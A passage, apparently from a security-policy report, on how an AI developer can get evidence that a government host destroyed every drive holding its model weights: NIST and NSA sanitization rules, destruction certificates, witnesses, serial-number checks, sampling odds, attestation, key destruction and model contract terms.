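Agencies outside NSA have their own procedures, and NIST offers them example roles. In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard make the system owner responsible for ensuring that maintenance and other contracts protect the drives and their data. The information owner must understand how sensitive the data is and ensure that someone supervises outside technicians. The system security officer handles day-to-day security. A property officer tracks drives that the agency has sanitized and then reused, donated or destroyed.

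The property officer's duties therefore begin after sanitization. None of the example roles specifically covers taking the drive from the rack to the grinder, when it may still hold readable weights. The host should give that job to a named person.

A developer holds none of these roles when its weights are on a government system. This includes the role of "information owner," a term NIST generally uses for an official with authority over the information. A developer that runs the system under contract may do some of the security officer's work, but the agency's officials still make the decisions. In effect, the government certifies its own work, much as a company would under the SL5 draft.

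This arrangement makes sense for the agency's own data, because the agency knows how sensitive that data is. It works less well for weights, because the agency's information owner may not know which model is on the drives, how far ahead of its competitors that model is, or when a successor will make it less valuable. The developer knows these things, so the contract could require it to state the weights' sensitivity in writing and update the statement every six months. The contract could also require the information owner to consult the developer before approving a weaker method than the contract specifies.

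### Verification and validation

Before the certificate is signed, verification should establish whether the operation finished, and validation should establish whether the result was good enough for the data on the drive. According to Blancco, the final 2025 edition of NIST's guide keeps this distinction and calls for organisations to do both.

To verify an erase command, staff check that it completed, look for errors and check the drive's health. For a degausser, they check that the machine finished its cycle. For a grinder, they inspect the pieces. Someone must then decide whether to accept the result. If they reject it, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell staff to try another technique or move to a more secure method.

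Three examples from the hypothetical site would pass verification but should fail validation:

- A program overwrites a 4-terabyte cache drive and correctly reports that it wrote to every location it could address. About 550 gigabytes of hidden flash may still contain old data.
- A degausser completes its cycle on a flash drive, whose data it can't erase.
- A grinder runs normally, but a worn screen lets through pieces 3 millimetres across instead of 2. Each piece has 2.25 times the intended area, so at the density used earlier it could hold 28 gigabytes instead of 12.5.

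Chandramouli and Hibbard give similar examples and also warn about unqualified staff, badly calibrated equipment and drives that seem to work but have areas the computer can no longer reach. A technician who can only read "operation successful" on a screen can verify an erasure, but validating it requires knowing the hardware well enough to recognise these problems.

The validator also decides how much risk to accept, but works for the host, which would lose much less than the developer if the weights leaked. A validator who accepts 20-millimetre pieces for drives that held routine office files may accept them for drives that held the model too. The developer can limit this discretion by having the contract specify the permitted erase commands, set a maximum piece size, and require staff to destroy any drive that reports an error.

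### The sample certificate

The draft calls for a certificate for each sanitized drive, though an organisation may skip certificates for large numbers of drives that hold barely sensitive data. The table fills in the draft's list of certificate details for one cache drive.

| Details on the certificate | Example | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model, serial number and any property number | Scanned from the label | Whether the label belonged to that drive |
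| Type and source of the drive | Flash memory, from server 42 | Where the drive had been before |
| Sensitivity before and after (optional) | The agency's own ratings | How valuable the weights were to the developer |
| Method and technique | Destroy, by disintegration | The size of the pieces |
| Tool and version | The grinder's make and model | Whether NSA listed it at the time |
| Verification method | Inspection of the debris | Which drive the pieces came from |
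| Destination, if known | A named recycler | Whether the debris arrived |
| Name, title, contact details and signature of those who verified and validated, with date and place | Two employees of the site | Whether they saw the drive go into the grinder |

NIST's list includes the names of the people who verified and validated the result, and NSA also asks for the names of those who did the work. An investigator would need both sets of names. NIST offers its form only as an example, so a contract can also require the piece size, the history of any encryption key and the date of the NSA equipment list that the host used.

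Paper certificates would be awkward for the hypothetical site's 1,780 drives (including boot drives). Chandramouli and Hibbard say that electronic records are likely to be the quickest to search and the most reliable to keep. With electronic certificates, the host can compare every serial number with its inventory in seconds. A single sheet stating that a contractor destroyed 1,780 drives is much weaker evidence, because the total would still be right if someone had swapped one drive for another.

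### What the federal controls require

NIST's SP 800-53 covers sanitization in a control called MP-6. Agencies choose controls from a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a failure of the system could cause. The basic control requires an organisation to sanitize media before disposal, reuse or release from its control, using a method strong enough for the information. Optional additions, called enhancements, cover records and testing. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* assigns them as follows:

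| Control | Requirement | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-6 | Sanitize media before disposal, release or reuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MP-6(1) | Review, approve, track, document and verify the work | No | No | Yes |
| MP-6(2) | Test equipment and procedures | No | No | Yes |
| MP-6(3) | Wipe portable storage before connecting it, in circumstances the organisation chooses | No | No | Yes |
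| MP-6(7) | Have two people authorise sanitization | No | No | No |
| MP-6(8) | Be able to purge or wipe systems remotely | No | No | No |

An agency with a moderate-impact system must sanitize its drives, but the moderate baseline doesn't include the enhancement that requires it to document and verify the work. The baseline does require the agency to update its equipment inventory when staff remove a part, and to document any transport of media outside controlled areas. The agency could therefore have good records of a drive leaving the rack and travelling to a contractor, but no record of its destruction. NIST's sanitization guide still recommends a certificate, and a developer can require one in the contract.

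The controls also have blanks for each organisation to fill in. In FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)*, the text of MP-6(2) leaves the organisation to decide how often it tests its equipment. One host might test its grinder every morning and another once a year, and both could meet the control. (FedRAMP is the government's programme for assessing cloud services. Its classes B, C and D follow the same pattern for MP-6 as NIST's low, moderate and high baselines.)

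An AI site can sensibly apply MP-6(3) by wiping a blank courier drive before copying the weights to it, but applying the same rule when the loaded drive arrives would erase the weights.

Dual authorization, the two-person rule in MP-6(7), seems the most useful of the optional measures for weights, though none of the three baselines requires it. NIST explains, in text that STIG Viewer reproduces from an earlier edition, that using two qualified people protects against errors and "false claims" of having done the work.

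Adding a second person for the 59 hours of handling would cost little, about $5,900 at an assumed $100 an hour. That person should watch the work, since someone who signs at the end of the day can only confirm what a colleague reported.

Classified systems follow a related but separate process. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) builds on NIST's baselines and sets out how agencies select controls for national security systems. A developer with weights on such a system should check which MP-6 enhancements apply.

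### What a defence inspector checks

The Defense Department inspects physical and procedural security against its Traditional Security Checklist. Improper disposal of classified drives, which the checklist rates as a high-severity failing, is one item. Another item, in STIG Viewer's *Classified Destruction* (2025), covers the equipment and plans for destroying drives. In the December 2025 edition, the inspector checks whether:

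- staff test and certify degaussers as the manufacturer requires;
- suitable wiping products are available for classified systems and for spills, when classified data ends up on the wrong system;
- the site has an approved machine for optical discs;
- retired classified equipment stays in a safe, vault or secure room until disposal;
- a site with little or no destruction equipment has arranged to use NSA's or another defence organisation's;
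- the site has arranged secure transport to wherever the destruction takes place.

A site without suitable equipment or plans gets a medium-severity finding. Failing to lock up old drives is a high-severity finding under a separate item, STIG Viewer's *Storage/Handling of Classified Documents, Media, Equipment* (2026). STIG Viewer's *Destruction of Classified and Unclassified Documents, Equipment and Media* (2026) also requires written destruction procedures, which staff must cover in their initial and annual security training. Missing procedures are a low-severity finding. Inspectors also look for the emergency plans in STIG Viewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2026).

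These checks can show that a site is able to destroy its drives properly, but not that it destroyed all of them. A site could pass all six without the inspector comparing any certificates with the inventory. The item on improper disposal comes closer, because the inspector has to check that the site sanitizes devices under current NSA guidance before they leave. But STIG Viewer's text of that item doesn't specify how many records to examine or require the inspector to look for drives without records.

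The checklist can also lag behind NSA's rules. STIG Viewer's *Classified Destruction* (2026), from the June edition, has the same six checks and still cites the December 2020 edition of NSA's manual, which NSA had replaced in February. The inspector checks that staff test a degausser on the manufacturer's schedule, but NSA now requires a test before each session.

A larger gap affects models on unclassified defence systems. STIG Viewer's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024) requires staff to overwrite working drives before they permanently leave the department, and to physically destroy any that they can't overwrite completely. The requirement doesn't distinguish flash drives from hard disks, so staff could overwrite all 1,440 cache drives, satisfy the inspector and release drives that still had weights in their spare flash. It does refer to NIST's guide for media with controlled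 unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive but unclassified data, but it is not clear that a commercial model's weights qualify.

### Private certification and cloud audits

Commercial hosts often hire a destruction company and rely on its certifications. All Green Recycling, itself a destruction company, points out that NIST doesn't certify vendors, so a host should be suspicious of any company that claims to be "NIST certified".

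The best-known private scheme is NAID AAA, run by the trade association i-SIGMA. Its auditors, who sometimes arrive unannounced, check employee screening, building security, custody of the material and the destruction process. R2, a certification for electronics recyclers, also covers data destruction and what happens to equipment that a recycler passes on to other companies. A company may be certified for only some kinds of media or services, so the host should confirm that the certification covers flash drives. The host should also agree separately with the company on how small the destroyed pieces must be.

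Certification is a reasonable way to choose a contractor because it excludes companies with no proper process. But an auditor who visited in March can't know what happened to a particular drive in June. The host still needs destruction certificates for its own drives and, preferably, an employee who watches the work.

Cloud audits have a similar limit. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, in the fuller version, tests whether they worked over several months. For drive disposal, the auditor typically reads the procedure and compares a sample of retired drives with their records. If the hypothetical site retired 1,600 drives and one had a false certificate, an auditor who picked 25 at random would have a 1.6% chance of picking that drive. With ten false certificates, the chance of picking at least one would be only about 15%. Even then, the auditor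 might not recognise a convincing fake.

Sampling is much better at detecting habitual carelessness than isolated losses. If a tenth of the certificates were missing, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. A clean audit is therefore good evidence that a provider usually follows its procedure, but weak evidence that no drive went missing.

### The Morgan Stanley case

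The drives from Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm that ended up in an internet auction were part of five years of failures to protect the personal data of about 15 million customers, described in the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022). The retired equipment included the contents of two data centres that the firm decommissioned in 2016, according to NYU's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC*, a record of the SEC's order.

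Morgan Stanley's moving company sold thousands of the firm's devices to another company, and some later reached an auction site. An IT consultant in Oklahoma bought some of the drives, according to the headline of Taylor (2022), *Oops. Morgan Stanley pays $35 million fine after customer data turns up*. The devices that Morgan Stanley recovered held thousands of pieces of unencrypted customer data, but it never recovered the vast majority.

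The firm found a separate problem while retiring servers from its local offices and branches. It compared its records and found that 42 servers were missing, all of which might have held unencrypted customer data. It also learned that the office equipment had encryption software that nobody had turned on for years.

The Treasury Department fined the firm $60 million in 2020, according to Resource Recycling. In August 2022 the firm finalised a $68.2 million settlement, which also required it to hire an outside company to look for lost devices. The SEC imposed a $35 million penalty that September, and the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The three amounts total $163.2 million, enough to buy 163,200 new drives at $1,000 each.

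A comparison of serial numbers identified the missing branch servers. Regular comparisons might have revealed the losses earlier, while someone could still remember who had moved the equipment. They would have been less reliable for the devices that the moving company sold, because a contractor that supplies the destruction records can sign a certificate for every drive it sells, and the serial numbers will still match.

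The check most likely to have caught the resale was to have a Morgan Stanley employee at the point of destruction compare the drives with the firm's own list of serial numbers. That person would soon have noticed that listed drives weren't arriving. The SEC found that the firm had failed to properly monitor the moving company's work over several years. Turning on the encryption in the missing branch servers would have protected their data even without a witness, as long as the keys stayed safe.

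A host that used the same kind of contractor for AI servers might not face a comparable fine, because the SEC enforced rules on customers' personal information, which would not cover a drive that held only model weights. A developer that wants the host to pay for a lost drive has to put that in the contract.

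## What evidence a developer can get from outside the facility

A developer that got its drives back could count and test them without relying on anyone else's word. On an unclassified system, a contract can require the host to return the drives, normally after purging each one. On a classified system, the developer will almost certainly never get the drives back, even if it paid for them.

### Why a classified site keeps the drives

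A drive takes on the classification of the system it is used in, whoever owns the data on it. Under the 2019 text of Policy 6-22, NSA protects a drive according to the most restricted data stored on it or accessible on the same system. A drive that moves to a more restricted system "permanently assumes the sensitivity" of that system. If a courier brings the weight file on a portable drive and staff plug the drive into a Top Secret network, the drive becomes Top Secret, even if the only file on it is a commercial product.

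GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, requires a drive that has been connected to a system to be given that system's classification, because the system may have copied data to it. GCSB says there is no guarantee against this unless the connection lets data flow only one way. Its rule allows a lower classification once the agency has confirmed that nothing was copied, but that is hard to confirm on a flash drive with hidden spare capacity. An older American policy from CNSS likewise tells agencies to label removable media with the highest classification of any system they have been in.

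Owning the drives doesn't help the developer much in verifying their destruction. According to the defence checklist on STIG Viewer, the procedure for sanitizing a classified drive can depend on who owns it, but the site still has to sanitize it before disposal. NSA's methods leave a drive inoperable, so the most a developer could get back is debris, which is poor evidence that every drive was destroyed. The 1,440 cache drives would produce about 144 kilograms of debris. One missing drive would reduce that by only 0.07%, which is probably less than the weight of the dust left in the grinder.

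Under NSA's 2019 text, a spare drive still in the vendor's shrink-wrap counts as unclassified, so the host could return it. An optical disc can also keep its lower classification if staff confirm that the classified system's disc drive is read-only. The weight file would fit on about ten 100-gigabyte Blu-ray discs, so a developer could in principle deliver the model on discs and take them home. A portable hard disk or flash drive may be used for only one transfer between systems of different classification. NSA replaced this text in 2023, so a developer would need to check the current rule first. Taking the discs home would account only for the delivery copy, and the site would still have 361 other copies.

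### What each side needs

The storage item on STIG Viewer (2026) requires classified drives to stay under the direct control of an authorised person, under guard, or in an approved safe or secure room. A drive therefore cannot be sent to an uncleared engineer at the developer's office.

The government also has reasons to limit what it tells the developer. A full parts list would show how much computing power a secret programme has. A visitor who comes to watch the hardware being ground up may see other equipment on the way. Regular reports from an isolated network give a dishonest insider a way to smuggle out other data. The government may also distrust the developer, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

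The developer wants proof because it can't cancel a stolen copy. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to steal models that can automate AI research. Good records also help after a theft. If a stolen model turns up and the developer has complete records from 19 of its 20 sites, it can look first at the remaining site. It also needs to decide whether a site that lost track of one model should receive the next.

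The government has to keep the drives and whatever is on them, while the developer mainly needs to know how many parts are unaccounted for, so their needs conflict less than they seem to. An agency can usually tell the developer that every part is accounted for without revealing anything else about the site.

### Certificates and witnesses

The developer can ask for six kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone.

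| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's certificate | Someone signed for the destruction of a listed drive | Whether the signature is truthful and the list complete | The host's staff |
| Cleared employee of the developer | The drives that the employee watched went into the grinder | Drives that never reached the room | Its own employee, and the agency that approves the employee's report |
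| Independent witness | The same, from someone with less at stake | The same | The witness |
| Serial-number reconciliation | Every listed drive has a matching record | False records and unlisted drives | Whoever made the original list |
| Remote attestation | A genuine accelerator was running known firmware when it signed a statement | The drives, and anything that happened later | The chip manufacturer, and everyone with physical access |
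| Key destruction | Nobody can use that copy of the key | Other copies of the key, and unencrypted weights | Everyone who has held the key |

A certificate of destruction is the easiest evidence to get and to fake, since the host can sign one for a drive it has sold. Faking is much harder if a developer's employee witnesses the destruction. But a security clearance doesn't entitle the employee to enter the room where it happens, so the contract has to provide for the visit.

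The witness also has to be able to report back. The NSA requires documented approval from a security officer and either a supervisor or government lead before anyone copies less restricted data from a classified system onto new media. Other agencies are likely to have similar controls, and a cleared witness can't simply describe the visit over the phone. The parties should agree on the wording of a short unclassified statement before the work starts.

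The same policy doesn't require the two people who verify each drive's destruction to work for the government, so a developer could ask for one of them to be its employee. Destroying all 1,780 drives could take a week or two, and that employee can't watch the crates all night. Numbered tamper-evident seals would show each morning whether anyone had opened the crates.

A developer's own witness is least likely to get access when relations have broken down, such as after an agency has banned the developer's products. The contract can name an independent witness in advance for this situation, such as an inspector general's office, another agency or a cleared auditor. An inspector general is still part of the government but doesn't usually answer to the people who run the hardware. A private auditor is outside the government but may want more work from the agency. Any witness needs enough technical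 knowledge to object to an ineffective method, such as degaussing a flash drive, which doesn't erase its data.

### Matching every serial number

A witness sees only the drives that arrive, so someone also has to compare them with a complete list. Suppose the hypothetical site received 1,680 drives for the servers' caches, shared storage and spares, plus 180 boot drives, for a total of 1,860. At closure, the records should balance:

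1,600 installed drives + 180 boot drives + 50 failed drives + 30 sealed spares = 1,860

If the host destroys everything except the sealed spares, the developer should expect 1,830 destruction records. Each has to match a different serial number on the list. The delivery drive and the drives in the staging server need entries too.

The original list of drives is the weak point, because a host that leaves a drive off it will never have to explain that drive's absence. The developer can check the list against the supplier's shipping records, which the host didn't write. This check is particularly useful if the developer chose the supplier or bought the servers. The developer should get the records before delivery, while they are still ordinary commercial documents.

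An agency that won't release its list can still prove later that it hasn't altered the list. It runs the list and a secret random number through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the list and testing their guess. The agency gives the developer only the fingerprint. At closure, the witness repeats the calculation inside the building, and a match shows that the list is the original. Since drives fail and staff replace them, the agency should issue a new fingerprint every quarter and keep the old lists.

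A Department of Defense cloud guide, since superseded, required hashing for evidence from security incidents so that investigators could detect later changes.

The full comparison shows that every listed drive has a record, and the witness confirms that the drives went into the grinder. Together they would have caught the swapped drive in the earlier inventory example and the resale in the Morgan Stanley case. They wouldn't catch a copy that someone made over the network or onto an unlisted drive.

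### Why sampling can't replace a full check

Checking only some of the drives would save time. A witness could pick 100 serial numbers at random from the list just before destruction starts and ask staff to produce those drives. The check has to come before destruction because nobody can find a particular drive in mixed debris.

Suppose 16 of the 1,600 drives are missing. The chance that all 100 selections come from the other 1,584 is:

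(1,584 ÷ 1,600) × (1,583 ÷ 1,599) × … × (1,485 ÷ 1,501) ≈ 35.4%

The witness therefore discovers at least one missing drive about 64.6% of the time. If only one drive is missing, the chance is 100 in 1,600, or 6.25%. Larger samples do better:

| Drives checked | Chance of finding a problem if 1 is missing | If 8 are missing | If 16 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.25% | 40% | 65% |
| 400 | 25% | 90% | 99% |
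| 800 | 50% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number eight matters because the eight cache drives in one server can together hold a complete copy of the weights. If a thief took all eight, a witness checking a sample of 100 drives would miss the theft about 60% of the time. If an administrator ever put the whole file on one drive, a thief would need only that drive, and the witness would have to check 1,520 drives for a 95% chance of noticing it was missing.

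Repeating the check has limited value. If a drive disappears in the first month and the host checks a new random sample of 100 drives every quarter for three years, the 12 checks have a 54% chance of including the missing drive at least once, and the thief may have had the model for years by the time one does.

Sampling also saves little money. At two minutes a drive, checking a sample of 100 takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and checking every drive takes about 53 hours. At $100 an hour, sampling saves about $5,000, which is trivial next to the value of a frontier model. Sampling makes more sense for finding faults that affect many drives at once, such as a worn grinder screen or a faulty erase command.

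### What remote attestation can show

Attestation appeals to developers because the evidence comes from the hardware itself. The developer sends the accelerator a random number, and the accelerator signs it together with a record of the firmware it started with, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer checks the signature. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old response.

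Thiergart and colleagues want this so that the owner of sensitive data can check an accelerator before sending it anything. It is much less suited to checking disposal, because a destroyed accelerator can't sign anything. If 719 of the 720 accelerators respond, the last one may have failed, lost power or been stolen. When the site closes, all 720 stop responding, whether the host destroyed or sold them.

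An accelerator could sign a final statement that its firmware had wiped its memory, but this would add little, since an hour without power clears the memory anyway. A signed result from a drive's purge command would be more useful, though the developer would still be trusting the manufacturer's firmware.

Even while the model is running, a developer could use attestation to confirm that every program on an accelerator was approved and still lose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that current systems can't prevent composition attacks, in which someone combines several authorised operations to get data out. They suggest having the firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger programs that have been tested as a whole.

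They also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that the signatures are valid and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. A developer should try to take part in these tests before the hardware enters a classified building, because the developer may never handle it again. The tests won't rule out later tampering. The TEE.fail attack showed that a person with physical access to a server can extract the keys and forge its attestations.

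If the network is isolated, someone has to carry the random numbers in and the signed answers out. A security officer can't tell by reading a signature whether it conceals other data, so the agency may prefer to check all 720 answers itself and release only the result. The developer would then have to trust the agency again.

### What destroying a key can show

A developer can encrypt the weights before sending them and later destroy the key, which takes a moment and doesn't require entering the building. This works best at a site with a network connection, where each server has to request the key from the developer when it starts. At an isolated site, the key has to be inside the building too, so the developer depends on the host to destroy it.

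Destroying a key protects only the copies still encrypted with it. Suppose a server crashes in the second month while loading the model and saves 300 gigabytes of readable weights to its boot drive. In the fifth month, an engineer turns on a cache that stores the decrypted file on a server's eight cache drives. When the developer destroys the key in the thirtieth month, the original file becomes useless, but the full copy on the cache drives and the fragment on the boot drive remain readable.

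A developer outside the building can rarely check whether the host has met the conditions for cryptographic erase. Chandramouli and Hibbard's July 2025 draft also recommends a separate sanitization policy for data and keys in backups or escrow, so the developer should ask whether the host has one.

Responding to a security incident can create further copies of the weights. The older Department of Defense guide required a cloud provider that discovered an incident in its own systems to capture the memory and image the drives of all known affected servers. The provider had to keep these copies for at least 90 days after reporting the incident. A memory capture can contain readable weights if the server was loading the model at the time. An image of a self-encrypting drive can also contain readable weights if it was taken while the drive was unlocked, because an unlocked drive decrypts the data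 it returns.

Under the guide, providers were also to encrypt what they captured, and only the government was to have the keys for data from its own systems. The developer can't make such a copy unreadable by destroying its own key, and may not know the copy exists. The developer should ask for the inventory to list incident captures, at least as a count. The guide recommended recording everyone who handled the evidence, so a host that followed it should know where these copies are.

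Proving that the key is gone is also difficult. A developer can see its own key server delete a key, but the host's server needed the key to read the weights, so a copy has been in the host's building. Attestation reduces the chance that someone kept that copy, but only if the hardware resisted tampering throughout.

Developers should destroy the key anyway, because doing so takes almost no effort and may be the only step they can take without the host's help. Destroying the key makes a lost drive less dangerous if the drive held only the encrypted file, but the drives should still be destroyed.

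### What companies and governments have published

Google and Microsoft both develop models and run data centres. They describe how they retire their own drives, and Google says it wipes its portable appliance when a customer returns it. The companies make these commitments as hosts, and they don't explain what proof another company would get if its model had been on the drives.

OpenAI's announcement about Los Alamos doesn't mention hardware disposal, and neither do the public accounts of the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that link the security of weights to a model's capabilities, but a general security goal doesn't establish who is responsible for accounting for the drives in a customer's building. The contracts may be more specific, but the parties haven't published any terms on destroying the hardware or proving that it was destroyed.

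The US Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets rules for cloud services that hold defence information up to the Secret level. One section covers retrieving and destroying data when a service ends, and another, less than a page long, covers reusing and disposing of storage hardware. A developer can reasonably ask a defence cloud provider how it meets both.

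The developer still can't rely on the guide to protect its interests. DISA wrote it for cloud providers, the defence organisations that use them and the officials who assess them, so a model developer is an intended reader only if it also offers a cloud service. The guide also doesn't cover systems classified above Secret, so a model in a Top Secret region comes under other rules.

Among proposals specifically for AI, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues asks for continuous checks of attestation and logs that reveal tampering, but includes no controls for disposing of used parts. The draft is only partial, so this omission doesn't show that they consider disposal unimportant, or that other proposals ignore it. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but note that this doesn't mean the staff endorse the whole document, so a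 developer's involvement in the draft isn't a promise to follow it.

### Model contract terms on evidence

The following terms are an original synthesis and don't come from any published contract or standard. They assume a classified site, and the time limits are suggestions.

1. Before the weights arrive, the host lists the serial number of every part that could store them, including boot drives, spares, the delivery drive and the staging server. It gives the developer a fingerprint of the list and issues a new one every quarter.
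2. The host updates the list whenever a part moves and compares it with the racks every quarter. It tells the developer within 24 hours if a part is missing.
3. The host records all other copies of the weights, including backups, crash dumps, fine-tuned versions and incident captures, and who holds the key to each.
4. The developer gives up any right to the return of parts from the classified system. In exchange, the host destroys each part by the method, and to the maximum piece size, that the contract specifies.
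5. Within 24 hours of the end of use, each party destroys its copies of the key made for this site and signs a statement of where it had kept them.
6. The host destroys every listed part within 90 days. If the law or an investigation requires it to keep any, it tells the developer how many and when it expects to destroy them.
7. A cleared employee of the developer watches the destruction and checks every serial number against the list. If the customer won't admit that person, an independent witness named in the contract does the same job. Neither may substitute a sample.
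8. Within 30 days of the destruction, the customer sends the developer an unclassified statement, signed by the witness, of how many parts the host listed, destroyed, kept and lost. If the totals are classified, the statement gives only the numbers kept and lost.
9. The parties treat a missing part as a readable copy of the whole model unless the host can show otherwise. The host pays for the investigation and an agreed share of the loss.
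10. These duties continue after the contract ends, no matter who ends it or why.

Terms 7 and 9 will probably be the hardest to negotiate, because one admits an outside witness and the other could make the customer pay heavily for losses. A customer that refuses to pay for losses might still accept the witness, which is the better term for a developer that mainly wants to prevent theft. Term 1 costs little, but the developer has to secure it before the courier leaves, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the starting list three years later.
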